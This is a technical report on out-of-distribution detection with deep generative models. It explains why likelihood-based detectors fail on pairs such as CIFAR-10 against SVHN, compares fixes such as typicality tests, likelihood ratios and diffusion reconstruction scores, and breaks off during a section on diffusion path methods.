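# Out-of-distribution detection in latent space and in input space for deep generative models

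## Generative models, latent spaces and the two detection tasks

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing data that come from a different distribution than the one that produced a model's training set. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). Some detectors use deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn a probability distribution from examples and can then produce new examples from it. These detectors need ordinary data and no labels, so they suit problems where anomalies are rare. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to medicine in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, since healthy scans are plentiful but scans of an uncommon disease are scarce.

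Out-of-distribution detection in input space scores the raw data, such as the 3,072 pixel values of a 32-by-32 color image. Detection in latent space scores a representation of the image that a network has learned. The second term is also used when there is no input, as when a chemist searches a generative model's latent space for new molecules and needs to know whether a proposed latent vector will decode to anything sensible.

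### Anomaly scores and how researchers grade them

A detector in either space gives each item a single anomaly score and flags the item as out-of-distribution (OOD) when the score exceeds a threshold. The likelihood score is the log-density that a model assigns to an input or to its representation. Low values indicate OOD items, so the log-density must be negated to serve as an anomaly score. The reconstruction score is the distance between an input and the model's reconstruction of it, and high values indicate OOD items.

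Most papers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. This area equals the probability that a random OOD item gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID item, with ties counting one half. For example, if four ID items score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two OOD items score 2.5 and 5, there are eight ID–OOD pairs. The OOD item at 2.5 scores higher than two ID items, and the one at 5 scores higher than all four. The OOD item therefore scores higher in six of the eight pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

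A score unrelated to the input would get an AUROC of 0.5. A value far below 0.5 means the score orders the two groups backwards. In *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026), for example, the pixel likelihood of a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) had an AUROC of 0.105 against SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The AUROC depends only on the ordering, so it does not help choose a threshold.

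FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%, and its meaning depends on which class the benchmark treats as positive. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold in the example must be low enough to flag both OOD items, so it also flags the ID items at 3 and 4, two of the four, for a rate of 0.5. If ID is the positive class, the detector must accept all four ID items, so it also accepts the OOD item at 2.5, one of the two. The rate is again 0.5, but only by coincidence. Detectors with almost equal AUROC can also differ considerably in FPR95. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025), two detectors had AUROCs of 0.877 and 0.875 on the same CIFAR-10 test, with FPR95 values of 51% and 61%.

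### What "latent space" means in each model

A variational autoencoder (VAE) treats each input as the product of a hidden vector, its latent code. The model draws a code z from a fixed distribution, the prior p(z), usually a standard normal, and a network called the decoder turns z into a distribution p(x|z) over inputs. The density of an input is then p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural decoder, so a second network, the encoder, supplies for each x an approximate distribution q(z|x) over the codes that could have produced it. Training maximizes the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

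ELBO(x) = E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)] ≤ log p(x)

The first term is large when the decoder rebuilds the input well from its code. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of codes for x is from the prior. Detectors replace the likelihood with the ELBO or with a closer estimate, the average of p(x|z)p(z)/q(z|x) over K codes drawn from the encoder.

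A VAE's latent space consists of compressed codes. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) considers inputs with more than 500 dimensions and codes with fewer than 100. A plain autoencoder also compresses its inputs but has no prior and assigns no density, so detection can use only the reconstruction score and distances between codes.

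A normalizing flow compresses nothing. It is an invertible map f between data and noise, so a 3,072-number image has a 3,072-number code, and running the map backwards recovers the image exactly, up to numerical error. Invertibility also gives an exact likelihood:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here p_Z is the density of the noise, normally a standard Gaussian, and the determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes volume near x. Bomatter and colleagues use a continuous flow, in which a differential equation carries noise to data. They draw a straight line from a noise vector Z to an image X, so that X_t = (1 − t)Z + tX, and train a network to predict the direction X − Z from the point X_t. Solving the differential equation backwards turns an image into its code. A perfectly trained flow maps ID images to standard Gaussian noise and any other distribution of images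 to some other distribution.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) writes the noisy version of a clean image x as x_t = α_t x + β_t ε, where ε is Gaussian noise and t runs from 1, the clean image, to 0, pure noise. A network called the denoiser estimates x from x_t. Training minimizes the squared error, so the ideal denoiser returns the average of the clean ID images that could have led to x_t. The model generates an image by starting from pure noise and denoising in steps. A detector can score an image by adding noise, denoising and measuring the distance between the result and the original. Diffusion training, like VAE training, yields a lower bound on the likelihood. The probability-flow equation, a deterministic equation that links images to noise, gives the likelihood itself up to numerical error.

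"Latent" can mean three different things in a diffusion model. The first is the noised image x_t at a chosen noise level, which has as many numbers as the original image and at low noise still contains most of its content. The second is the noise vector at the end of the probability-flow path, which plays the same role as a flow's code. The third is the set of activations inside the denoiser as it processes x_t. Javid and colleagues measure the reconstruction error from the noised image and how strongly the activations respond to small changes in x_t.

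A latent diffusion model combines two of these designs. An autoencoder compresses each image into a code, and a diffusion model then learns the distribution of these codes instead of the pixels. Its likelihood is therefore a density over codes. The autoencoder's decoder turns generated codes into images.

All of these representations belong to the generative model that a detector uses. Many papers instead use "latent space" for the vectors that a separately trained network, such as a classifier, computes from images. Järve and colleagues, for example, train a diffusion model on activations from the next-to-last layer of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and describe the result as a sort of latent diffusion model without a decoder. "Encoder features" is a clearer name for such vectors because training a classifier does not encourage it to keep information that doesn't help separate its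 classes, which is also why Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato object to classifier-based detection. There is also no decoder to test whether a given feature vector decodes to something sensible.

### Input detection and code detection

The two problems that share the name "latent-space detection" have different inputs and different right answers.

Input detection uses training inputs x₁, …, x_N, drawn independently from a distribution p*, to decide whether a single test input x* came from p* or from some other distribution. A detector may score the pixels directly, or encode the input and score the code, so that s(x) = a(e(x)) for an encoder e and some function a. Both are input detection because both decide whether the input x* came from p*.

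Given a trained decoder and a latent vector z* that was not encoded from an input, code detection is the task of deciding whether z* lies outside the region where the decoder was trained. One way to define this region for a VAE is to average the encoder's distributions over the whole training set, q(z) = (1/N) Σ q(z|x_i), and call z* OOD when q(z*) falls below a cutoff. The problem comes up when an optimizer searches latent space for, say, a molecule with a better property. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato explain that the search has to reach new objects without moving so far from the training data that the decoder returns meaningless or invalid ones.

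The two tasks also differ in how test points get their labels. In input detection, each test image is labeled by its origin. A latent code proposed by an optimizer has no such origin, and a benchmark would need a label for every point in the latent space, which is one reason Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato found suitable benchmarks lacking in 2019.

A toy model in the plane shows how the two tasks can give different results. Let the training data be the points (t, t) with t between 0 and 1. The encoder averages the two coordinates, and the decoder maps a code z to the point (z, z). The model reconstructs every training point perfectly, and the training codes fill the interval from 0 to 1.

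The input (0.2, 0.8) lies off the line and is OOD, but its code is 0.5, in the middle of the training codes. Input detection should reject the point, but code detection should accept the code, because the decoder behaves at 0.5 as it was trained to. The code 10, chosen directly rather than encoded from an input, is far outside the training interval, so code detection should reject it. But it decodes to (10, 10), which is valid if any point with equal coordinates counts as a valid object.

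*Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* (Huang, He and Lui, 2024) sorts a VAE's OOD inputs by the same two properties: whether the code mixes with ID codes and whether the reconstruction is good. The toy model gives examples of three of the four combinations.

| Code of the OOD input | Reconstruction | Example in the plane | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Poor | (0.2, 0.8), error 0.42 | Reconstruction error |
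| Unusual | Good | (10, 10), error 0 | Distance from the training codes |
| Unusual | Poor | (9, 11), error 1.41 | Either |
| Ordinary | Good | None with this decoder | Neither |

### An OOD image with an ordinary code

Because encoders compress images, it is hard to avoid giving some OOD images codes typical of in-distribution images. A linear encoder from 3,072 pixel values to 100 latent numbers leaves at least 2,972 independent directions in which an image can change while its code stays the same. Neural encoders are not linear, but they must also map many different images to the same code. Huang and colleagues trained a VAE with 100-dimensional codes on CIFAR-10 and compared the lengths of its code vectors for CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The two histograms partly overlap, which suggests but does not establish that the codes are similar, since two vectors of equal length can point in different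 directions.

Even when an OOD image and an ID image have nearly the same code, the reconstruction error can still reveal the OOD image if the decoder is smooth. Suppose that an OOD image lies at least a distance m from every ID image, that the model reconstructs ID images to within r, and that moving a code by δ moves the decoder's output by at most Lδ. If the OOD image's code is within δ of some ID image's code, the triangle inequality puts its reconstruction error at m − r − Lδ or more. With m = 10, r = 1, δ = 0.2 and L = 5, the error is at least 8. With L = 50, the bound is −1 and guarantees nothing. The case in the bottom row of the table therefore requires a steep decoder, one that maps nearby codes to very different images. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for VAEs, that with high probability either the codes or the reconstruction error must separate ID from OOD images.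 They concede that its constants are hard to track for a real network.

The evidence conflicts on whether OOD images can be detected from full-size codes. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, ran images along the probability-flow path of diffusion models that had not been trained on such images. Models trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, both mapped CIFAR-10 and SVHN images to nearly standard Gaussian noise. Bomatter and colleagues report the opposite for their flow, which maps OOD images to noise vectors that fail statistical tests of normality and independence. A detector built on those tests reached an AUROC of 0.946 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 0.671 against CelebA.

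They attribute the difference to flows being deterministic and diffusion being stochastic. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Heng and colleagues also integrate a deterministic equation. A more likely reason is that the noise was judged differently. Heng and colleagues inspected images of the noise by eye and noted that some still showed traces of the original image, whereas a formal test on 3,072 numbers can detect departures from normality that the eye misses. The tests also give false positives, since ID photographs with large patches of constant background also map to noise that fails the normality test.

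### A distant code that decodes to a valid object

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, found the opposite problem in plain autoencoders. They trained each model on a single digit from MNIST, a set of handwritten numerals. A model with 16 latent numbers, trained only on zeros, reconstructed some other digits with less error than at least 48% of the test zeros. They attribute this to these digits lying close to the surface of images the decoder can produce, but at codes far from any training code, like the point (10, 10) in the plane.

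To test this, they added a second term to the reconstruction error, the Mahalanobis distance from the average training code, which measures distance relative to the spread of the training codes. For models of the digit 2 with 16 latent numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.827 to 0.938, as expected if the other digits that the models reconstructed well had unusual codes. But for the digit 5 with only two latent numbers, the AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.802, perhaps because such a small space forces the codes of other digits close to those of the fives.

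The codes in this experiment came from real images, but a decoder's output depends only on the vector, so an optimizer that proposed one of those distant vectors would get the same legible digit. Whether code detection should reject that vector depends on the purpose. A rule meant to keep a search close to the training codes would discard a valid object, while a rule based on validity would accept a digit that the model never trained on. Diffusion models show a similar effect when the noised image serves as the code. Javid and colleagues found that a denoiser trained on CelebA faces produced plausible reconstructions of SVHN house numbers.

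### Kinds of shift

How well any score works depends on how the OOD data differ from the training data. The difference can be a semantic shift in what the input shows, such as a new class of object, or a covariate shift in how the same content appears, because of blur, noise or a different camera. Results vary widely even among the covariate shifts in CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 images with synthetic corruptions. The flow-based detector of Bomatter and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.97 on images with compression artifacts but 0.60 on images with altered contrast.

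Near-OOD data closely resemble the training data and far-OOD data plainly differ from them, but researchers draw the line in different places. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) calls data near-OOD when they are semantically similar and far-OOD when they differ greatly in both meaning and style, as with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For Abdi and colleagues, near-OOD means unseen classes from the same medical dataset, and far-OOD means images from other datasets. Järve and colleagues follow OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark suite that sorts whole datasets into near and far. For a model of CIFAR-10, the object photographs of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near, while handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes are far. In the same comparison, a nearest-neighbor detector on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, scored 0.816 on near-OOD data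 and 0.932 on far-OOD data, so the distinction does track difficulty to some extent. Because the definitions differ, however, a near-OOD result under one is weak evidence of performance under another.

Pairs of datasets often mix the two kinds of shift unintentionally. For example, CelebA portraits have a higher resolution than CIFAR-10 images, so an experimenter has to resize one set. Bomatter and colleagues report that the diffusion-based detector of Heng and colleagues separated the two almost perfectly when the CIFAR-10 images were enlarged, with an AUROC of 0.999, but that its AUROC fell to 0.502 when the CelebA images were shrunk. Enlarging had blurred the CIFAR-10 images, so the detector was picking up a covariate shift introduced by the resizing and made almost no use of the difference between faces and trucks.

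Some data labeled OOD may hardly differ from the training distribution. Huang and colleagues tested mirrored CIFAR-10 images as OOD data, and every method with a listed result had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53. A mirrored photograph of a truck still looks like an ordinary photograph of a truck. If a distribution were exactly symmetric under mirroring, the ID and OOD sets would follow the same distribution, and any score, in any space, would have an expected AUROC of 0.5.

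The rest of this report is about which space better separates anomalies from ordinary data, for which anomalies, and how to test this. For input detection, this mainly means comparing scores computed on pixels with scores computed on encoder features, while holding the kind of shift fixed. For code detection, pixels are available only after decoding, and the question is whether a score computed from the vector or its decoded output can predict where the decoder becomes unreliable.

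## Scoring inputs directly: how likelihood fails and what replaced it

The simplest detector built on a generative model puts a threshold on the density p(x) that the model assigns to an input x. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994, estimating the density of the training inputs and refusing to make a prediction wherever it was too low. If one knew the distribution q of the OOD data, the best test would rank inputs by the ratio p(x)/q(x). When q is uniform over the input space, q(x) is constant and the ratio ranks inputs exactly as p(x) does, so thresholding p(x) amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are uniformly distributed. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, count Bishop's paper as the earliest likelihood-ratio approach to novelty detection that they know of.

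Most OOD images that matter in practice look nothing like uniform noise, and for them the threshold can fail badly. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested it on Glow, which is a normalizing flow, a VAE, and PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. When trained on FashionMNIST, which contains small gray pictures of clothes, all three models gave higher likelihoods to MNIST digits than to the clothes. When trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, all three gave higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to the photographs. Glow also gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to its training data when trained on CelebA, and to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when trained on ImageNet.

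They report likelihoods in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN. Over an image's 3,072 pixel values, the gap of 1.075 bits adds up to about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The histograms show that the gap comes from a shift of the whole dataset rather than from a few outliers.

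Averaging five separately trained Glow models barely changed the likelihood gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. The failure occurs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Images of a single constant color had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

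### What the analysis of constant-volume flows explains

A flow's log-likelihood is the log-density of the code plus a volume term. Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN codes had a slightly lower density than CIFAR-10 codes, as detection requires, but that the volume term was higher for SVHN by a larger amount. They then built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. This model still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, so the volume term cannot be the only cause.

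For this constant-volume model they could work out roughly when a dataset q should score above the training distribution p*. They expanded the log-density to second order around a point x₀ and assumed that both datasets have their mean there, which is close to true for CIFAR-10 and SVHN:

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*)}

Here Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the pixels. With a Gaussian latent density of variance σ², the right-hand side becomes

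(1/2σ²) (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

The three numbers are the amounts by which the total pixel variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN in each color channel, and the α's depend on the network's weights. Since squares are never negative, SVHN gets the higher likelihood for essentially any weights. Replacing the Gaussian with another log-concave density, such as a Laplace, does not change the sign of the difference. SVHN has about the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, in the paper's words.

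The formula implies that pulling pixel values toward middle gray should raise an image's likelihood, and this happened for both datasets. It also correctly predicts the ranking of datasets under the ImageNet model, where those with less variance scored higher. But the expansion is local, and its authors call it crude. It also does not cover ordinary Glow, whose coupling layers rescale pixels as well as shift them.

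### Architecture and image complexity

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced the problem to what the layers of a flow learn to do. A coupling layer splits the image into a part it leaves alone, x_id, and a part it changes:

y_change = (x_change + t(x_id)) · exp(s(x_id))

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from the unchanged part. The log-likelihood includes the sum of the s values, so training increases s. A large s would also enlarge the code and lower its density, unless t first cancels most of x_change. The likelihood is therefore high whenever the network can predict the pixels in x_change from the unchanged ones.

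In a standard flow, the hidden and visible pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so the network can predict a hidden pixel from the color of its neighbors. This works equally well on digits and shirts. To remove the shortcut, Kirichenko and colleagues made each layer predict the bottom half of the image from the top half, or the reverse. The first layer predicted poorly, as expected, but the second and third predicted almost perfectly, even on MNIST digits that the model had never trained on, because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half and the later layers decoded it.

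If this account is right, changing the architecture should change detection even when the training objective stays the same. For flows trained on FashionMNIST, narrowing the network that computes s and t to 50 or 10 dimensions reversed the ranking, and FashionMNIST then scored well above MNIST. For flows trained on CelebA, the same change reduced the gap, but SVHN still scored slightly higher. The flows had enough capacity to separate the datasets, since they did so when training explicitly pushed down the likelihood of the OOD set. Maximum likelihood alone does not require this separation. For any bounded density, there is provably another with identical values on every training image and an arbitrarily high value on any finite set of other images.

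Serrà and colleagues (2019) found that flows assign higher likelihoods to simpler images, measuring simplicity by how far a standard compressor such as PNG can shrink the file. If this explains the failure, subtracting the effect of compressibility should repair the score. The two explanations are compatible, since simple images tend to contain large patches of one color, where a coupling layer predicts hidden pixels best.

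### Typical sets

Another possible explanation is that the likelihoods are correct and the threshold is wrong. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) points out that in high dimensions, a distribution's highest-density points can be ones it almost never produces.

In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the log-density at distance r from the origin is r²/2 nats lower than at the origin. Samples lie at a distance of about √3072 ≈ 55.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so the log-density at the origin is about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample. Yet samples almost never fall near the origin, because the region around it has so little volume. The volume of a thin shell grows as r³⁰⁷¹, and the product of this volume and the density, r³⁰⁷¹ e^(−r²/2), peaks at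 about 55.4. Multiplying a typical sample by 0.9 raises its log-density by about 292 nats but moves it to a distance of 49.9, and the chance that a sample lands within 50 of the origin is less than one in a trillion.

Samples fall in the typical set, the set of points whose negative log-density is close to its average value, the entropy. If SVHN images are like points near the origin, even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give them a high likelihood, so a detector should flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. This would also explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 does not generate house numbers.

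### Misestimated densities

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject this account and attribute the failures to the models. For SVHN's house numbers to have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, that distribution would have to be able to produce them. CIFAR-10's classes are animals and vehicles, so Zhang et al. think the true density of a house number is far more likely to be zero, though they grant that nobody can test this.

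They also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, typical long sequences of tosses have about 75% heads. The all-heads sequence is not in the typical set, although it is more probable than any sequence that is. Swapping it for one of the typical sequences gives a set of the same size with a slightly larger total probability. The typical set's small size and high total probability therefore cannot justify choosing it as the boundary.

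If the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data did overlap, a worse model could even be the better detector. Zhang and colleagues showed this by treating one trained Glow as the true distribution and fitting a second Glow to 40,000 samples from it for only 50 epochs. The second model fit the samples less well (3.67 bits per dimension, against 3.45 for the first) but separated them better from CelebA faces (an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.96).

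In their own explanation, a small error in the model is enough to cause the failure. In a variant of their example, the true distribution consists of a million equally likely images, and a model moves 1% of the probability evenly onto 100 images outside that set. Each of the 100 is now about 100 times as likely as any genuine image. Yet 99% of the model's samples are still genuine, and the average log-likelihood of genuine images has dropped by only 0.01 nats. Good samples and good test likelihoods are therefore weak evidence that a model will detect anomalies. Such errors should also be correctable, and Zhang and colleagues were able to lower the likelihood of OOD images in PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, without lowering the likelihood of ID images.

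### Entropy and intrinsic dimension

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem start from an identity for the average log-likelihood that a model P_θ assigns to data from a distribution Q:

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q)

The divergence measures how badly the model fits Q, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q. A dataset with low entropy can therefore score above the training data even if the model fits it much worse. This predicts the one-way failures, since SVHN presumably has lower entropy than CIFAR-10, although nobody can reliably estimate the entropy of image datasets. However, if the datasets do not overlap and the model is perfect, the divergence is infinite and the OOD data get a likelihood of zero.

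Kamkari and colleagues (2024) explain the failure geometrically. The local intrinsic dimension at a point is the number of directions in which the data, or a model's density, extend around it. Simple images vary in few directions, and density concentrated around such a thin region can be very high even when the region holds very little probability. Suppose a model gives images of house numbers one millionth of its total probability, in the form of a Gaussian. The small weight lowers their log-density by 13.8 nats, but shrinking the Gaussian to a hundredth of its width in 1,000 of the 3,072 directions raises its peak log-density by about 4,600 nats. By this account, an image with a high likelihood and a low local intrinsic dimension is OOD, so their detector flags such images as well as those with low likelihoods.

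These accounts conflict less than their proponents suggest, and mainly over whether a perfect model would also fail. Advocates of typical sets say it could, while Zhang and colleagues say it would not. Every real model misplaces some probability. The arguments about entropy and dimension explain why even a tiny misplaced amount is enough to cause failure when it falls on simple images, and the work on coupling layers explains why it falls there. Changing the architecture or adding a penalty altered the ranking while the training data stayed the same, which favors misestimation as the root cause.

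### Why every correction has a blind spot

Most of the work that followed kept the generative model and changed the score. But Zhang and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the OOD data, no score is guaranteed to do better than chance, even if it uses the exact density of the ID data. A score reduces each image to one number, so many different images have the same score. One can therefore construct an OOD distribution by moving the ID distribution's probability among images with equal scores. The scores of ID and OOD images then have the same distribution, so the detector does no better than chance.

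They illustrate the theorem with a standard Gaussian in the plane. They rotate each sample (x₁, x₂) about the origin until it lies on the diagonal, at a point (z, z) with z² = (x₁² + x₂²)/2. This turns the round cloud of samples into a line, but every point keeps its distance from the origin and hence its density. Neither a threshold on the density nor a test for typical densities can therefore tell the two apart. Detection is still possible, but the theorem implies that each score below works only for some kinds of OOD data.

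### Ratios and compressors

Likelihood-ratio scores subtract the log-density under a second model, r:

log p(x) − log r(x), with low values read as OOD

Ren and colleagues (2019) train r on randomly perturbed copies of the training images, so that it captures background and little else. In the average over any dataset the entropy cancels, leaving −KL(Q ‖ P) + KL(Q ‖ R), which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem offer as the reason why ratios work. Serrà and colleagues use a compressor in place of the second model:

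S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x), with high values read as OOD

Here L(x) is the length of the compressed image in bits. For a good compressor, this is roughly −log₂ r(x), where r is some general model of images.

Both corrections did well on Glow and PixelCNN. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, tried them on VAEs, where they turned out to be less reliable, and proposed a score of their own. Likelihood regret measures how much the ELBO of an image improves when one tunes the distribution of its code to that image alone:

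LR(x) = max_τ ELBO(x; τ) − ELBO(x; τ_enc), with high values read as OOD

The decoder stays fixed, τ is the mean and variance of the code, and τ_enc is the value that the trained encoder supplies. The encoder has learned to give nearly optimal codes for ID images, so tuning should gain little for them and more for unfamiliar images. The narrow latent space keeps the tuning from fitting everything perfectly. These are the AUROCs that Xiao and colleagues report for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10:

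| OOD data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction (PNG) | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.265 | 0.912 | 0.875 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.641 | 0.714 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.494 | 0.632 | 0.624 | 0.691 |
| Constant color | 0.258 | 0.470 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.994 |

The plain likelihood detects random noise perfectly. Of the cases tested, noise is the closest to uniform anomalies, for which a density threshold is the right test. The complexity correction gets noise almost entirely wrong, because noise hardly compresses and the resulting large L(x) makes it look ordinary. The correction also depends on the compressor, and replacing PNG with JPEG 2000 lowered the AUROC on LSUN from 0.624 to 0.315.

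Xiao and colleagues suspect that the ratio fails because a VAE's likelihoods differ less between datasets. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was 0.49 bits per dimension under their VAE and 1.40 under their Glow. Likelihood regret does not fail catastrophically in any row of the table, but it is weak on faces and scenes. It also requires a separate optimization for every test image and relies on the VAE's bottleneck.

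### Ensembles and typicality tests

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) train several generative models and combine them in a score that they take from the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, or WAIC:

WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)], with low values read as OOD

The mean and variance are taken across the models in the ensemble. The variance term helps only if the likelihoods of OOD images vary enough between models to outweigh their high mean. Choi and colleagues reported good results on some of the hard dataset pairs, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce them in 2019. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) repeats figures that Morningstar and colleagues measured in 2020, in which WAIC has an AUROC of 0.143 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, hardly better than the raw likelihood.

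The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues takes a batch of M images and compares their average negative log-likelihood with the entropy H of the model, which they estimate as the average over the training set:

ε̂ = |−(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H|, with high values read as OOD

To set the threshold, they draw many batches from held-out ID data and see how large ε̂ usually gets. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of ID batches. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that in most applications, images do not arrive in batches that are entirely ID or entirely OOD. The formula can also be applied to single images (M = 1). In figures from Morningstar and colleagues, this version has an AUROC of 0.870 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but 0.548 against CIFAR-100.

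The test cannot work when OOD images have likelihoods similar to those of in-distribution images. Nalisnick and colleagues found that under a Glow model trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR images peak at almost the same value, so no threshold could reject one and keep the other. Results also depend on the model. The same researchers trained models on FashionMNIST and tested them on batches of two images from NotMNIST (letters in assorted typefaces). The test flagged 99% of these batches when it used a VAE, 8% with Glow and 1% with PixelCNN. With 25 images per batch, the rate rose to 100% for Glow but stayed at 1% for PixelCNN.

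The same idea can be applied to a flow's codes by measuring how far a code's length is from √d, where d is the number of dimensions. This did worse than the likelihood version. With the CIFAR-10 Glow, it flagged only 35% of SVHN batches of 25 images, while the likelihood version flagged them all. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, attribute this to reducing a whole vector to its length. In five dimensions, the code (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) has exactly the typical length, though its first entry is unusually large and the others are all zero. The problem is worse in higher dimensions. A standard normal variable exceeds √5 in absolute value about 2.5% of the time, but in 3,072 dimensions the corresponding code has a first entry 55 standard deviations from zero and still passes the test.

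Their remedy uses the whole code z = f(x). A flow's reconstructions are exact only up to rounding errors, and these grow where the inverse map is steep, which Osada and colleagues expect to happen off the region of the ID data. They amplify the effect by nudging the code before decoding it:

R(x) = ‖x − f⁻¹(z + λ ξ(z) z/‖z‖)‖, where ξ(z) = −sign(‖z‖ − √d) · ((‖z‖ − √d)/√d)²

The nudge is close to zero for codes of typical length and grows as the length deviates, so atypical images get a larger reconstruction error. The reported average AUROC on full-size ImageNet photographs is above 0.95. Like the length test, the penalty misses atypical codes of ordinary length, which can be detected only through rounding error.

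The density of states estimator by Morningstar and colleagues fits a joint density to several statistics of the model, rather than using the likelihood alone, and flags images whose combination of values is rare. In the comparison by Rouzoumka and colleagues, its AUROC averages 0.928 over nine dataset pairs, although it too reaches only 0.571 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

### Reconstruction with diffusion models

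Diffusion models let detectors compute new quantities from the denoiser's outputs. Researchers turned to these because likelihood fails in diffusion models as it did in earlier ones, with an AUROC of 0.091 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN in the same comparison.

Graham and colleagues (2023) treat the diffusion model as an autoencoder whose bottleneck the user can adjust. They compute the reconstruction error after noising and denoising, as described earlier, but at many noise levels, which avoids having to pick one in advance. Light noise leaves so much of the image intact that even an unfamiliar one comes back nearly unchanged, while heavy noise erases so much that even an ID image comes back different. To put the levels on a common scale, they compare each error with its usual size on ID images, then average the results.

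LMD, by Liu and colleagues (2023), masks part of the image and has a diffusion model fill in the gap (inpainting). For an ID image, the filled-in part should resemble the original, whereas for an OOD image it should look more like the model's training data. LMD repeats this several times and measures the distance between the original and the completed images. The mask has to hide enough of the object that the model can't reconstruct it from the visible part, much as a coupling layer can predict pixels from their neighbors.

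Both methods struggle when an OOD image shares its background with the training data, because the background dominates the distance. Projection Regret (2023) subtracts this contribution. It noises and denoises the test image x to get a nearby ID-like image Π(x), called its projection, and then projects the result again. In outline, the score is

d(x, Π(x)) − d(Π(x), Π(Π(x)))

where d is a perceptual distance, one that compares images by the activations of a pretrained network. The projection keeps the background but replaces unfamiliar content. Whatever distance the background causes should appear in both terms and cancel, leaving the part due to the content. The logic is that of the likelihood ratio, with distances in place of log-densities. The use of a pretrained network for d also means that the score no longer depends on pixels and the generative model alone.

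### Paths, covariances and symmetries

DiffPath, the method of Heng and colleagues, scores an image without reconstructing it. It follows the image along the probability-flow path toward noise and measures how fast the path changes and how much it bends. In practice, it sums the norms of the denoiser's noise predictions, and of the changes between successive predictions, over about ten steps. A simple density model fitted to these sums on ID images then gives the anomaly score. The diffusion model does not need to have been trained on the ID data.

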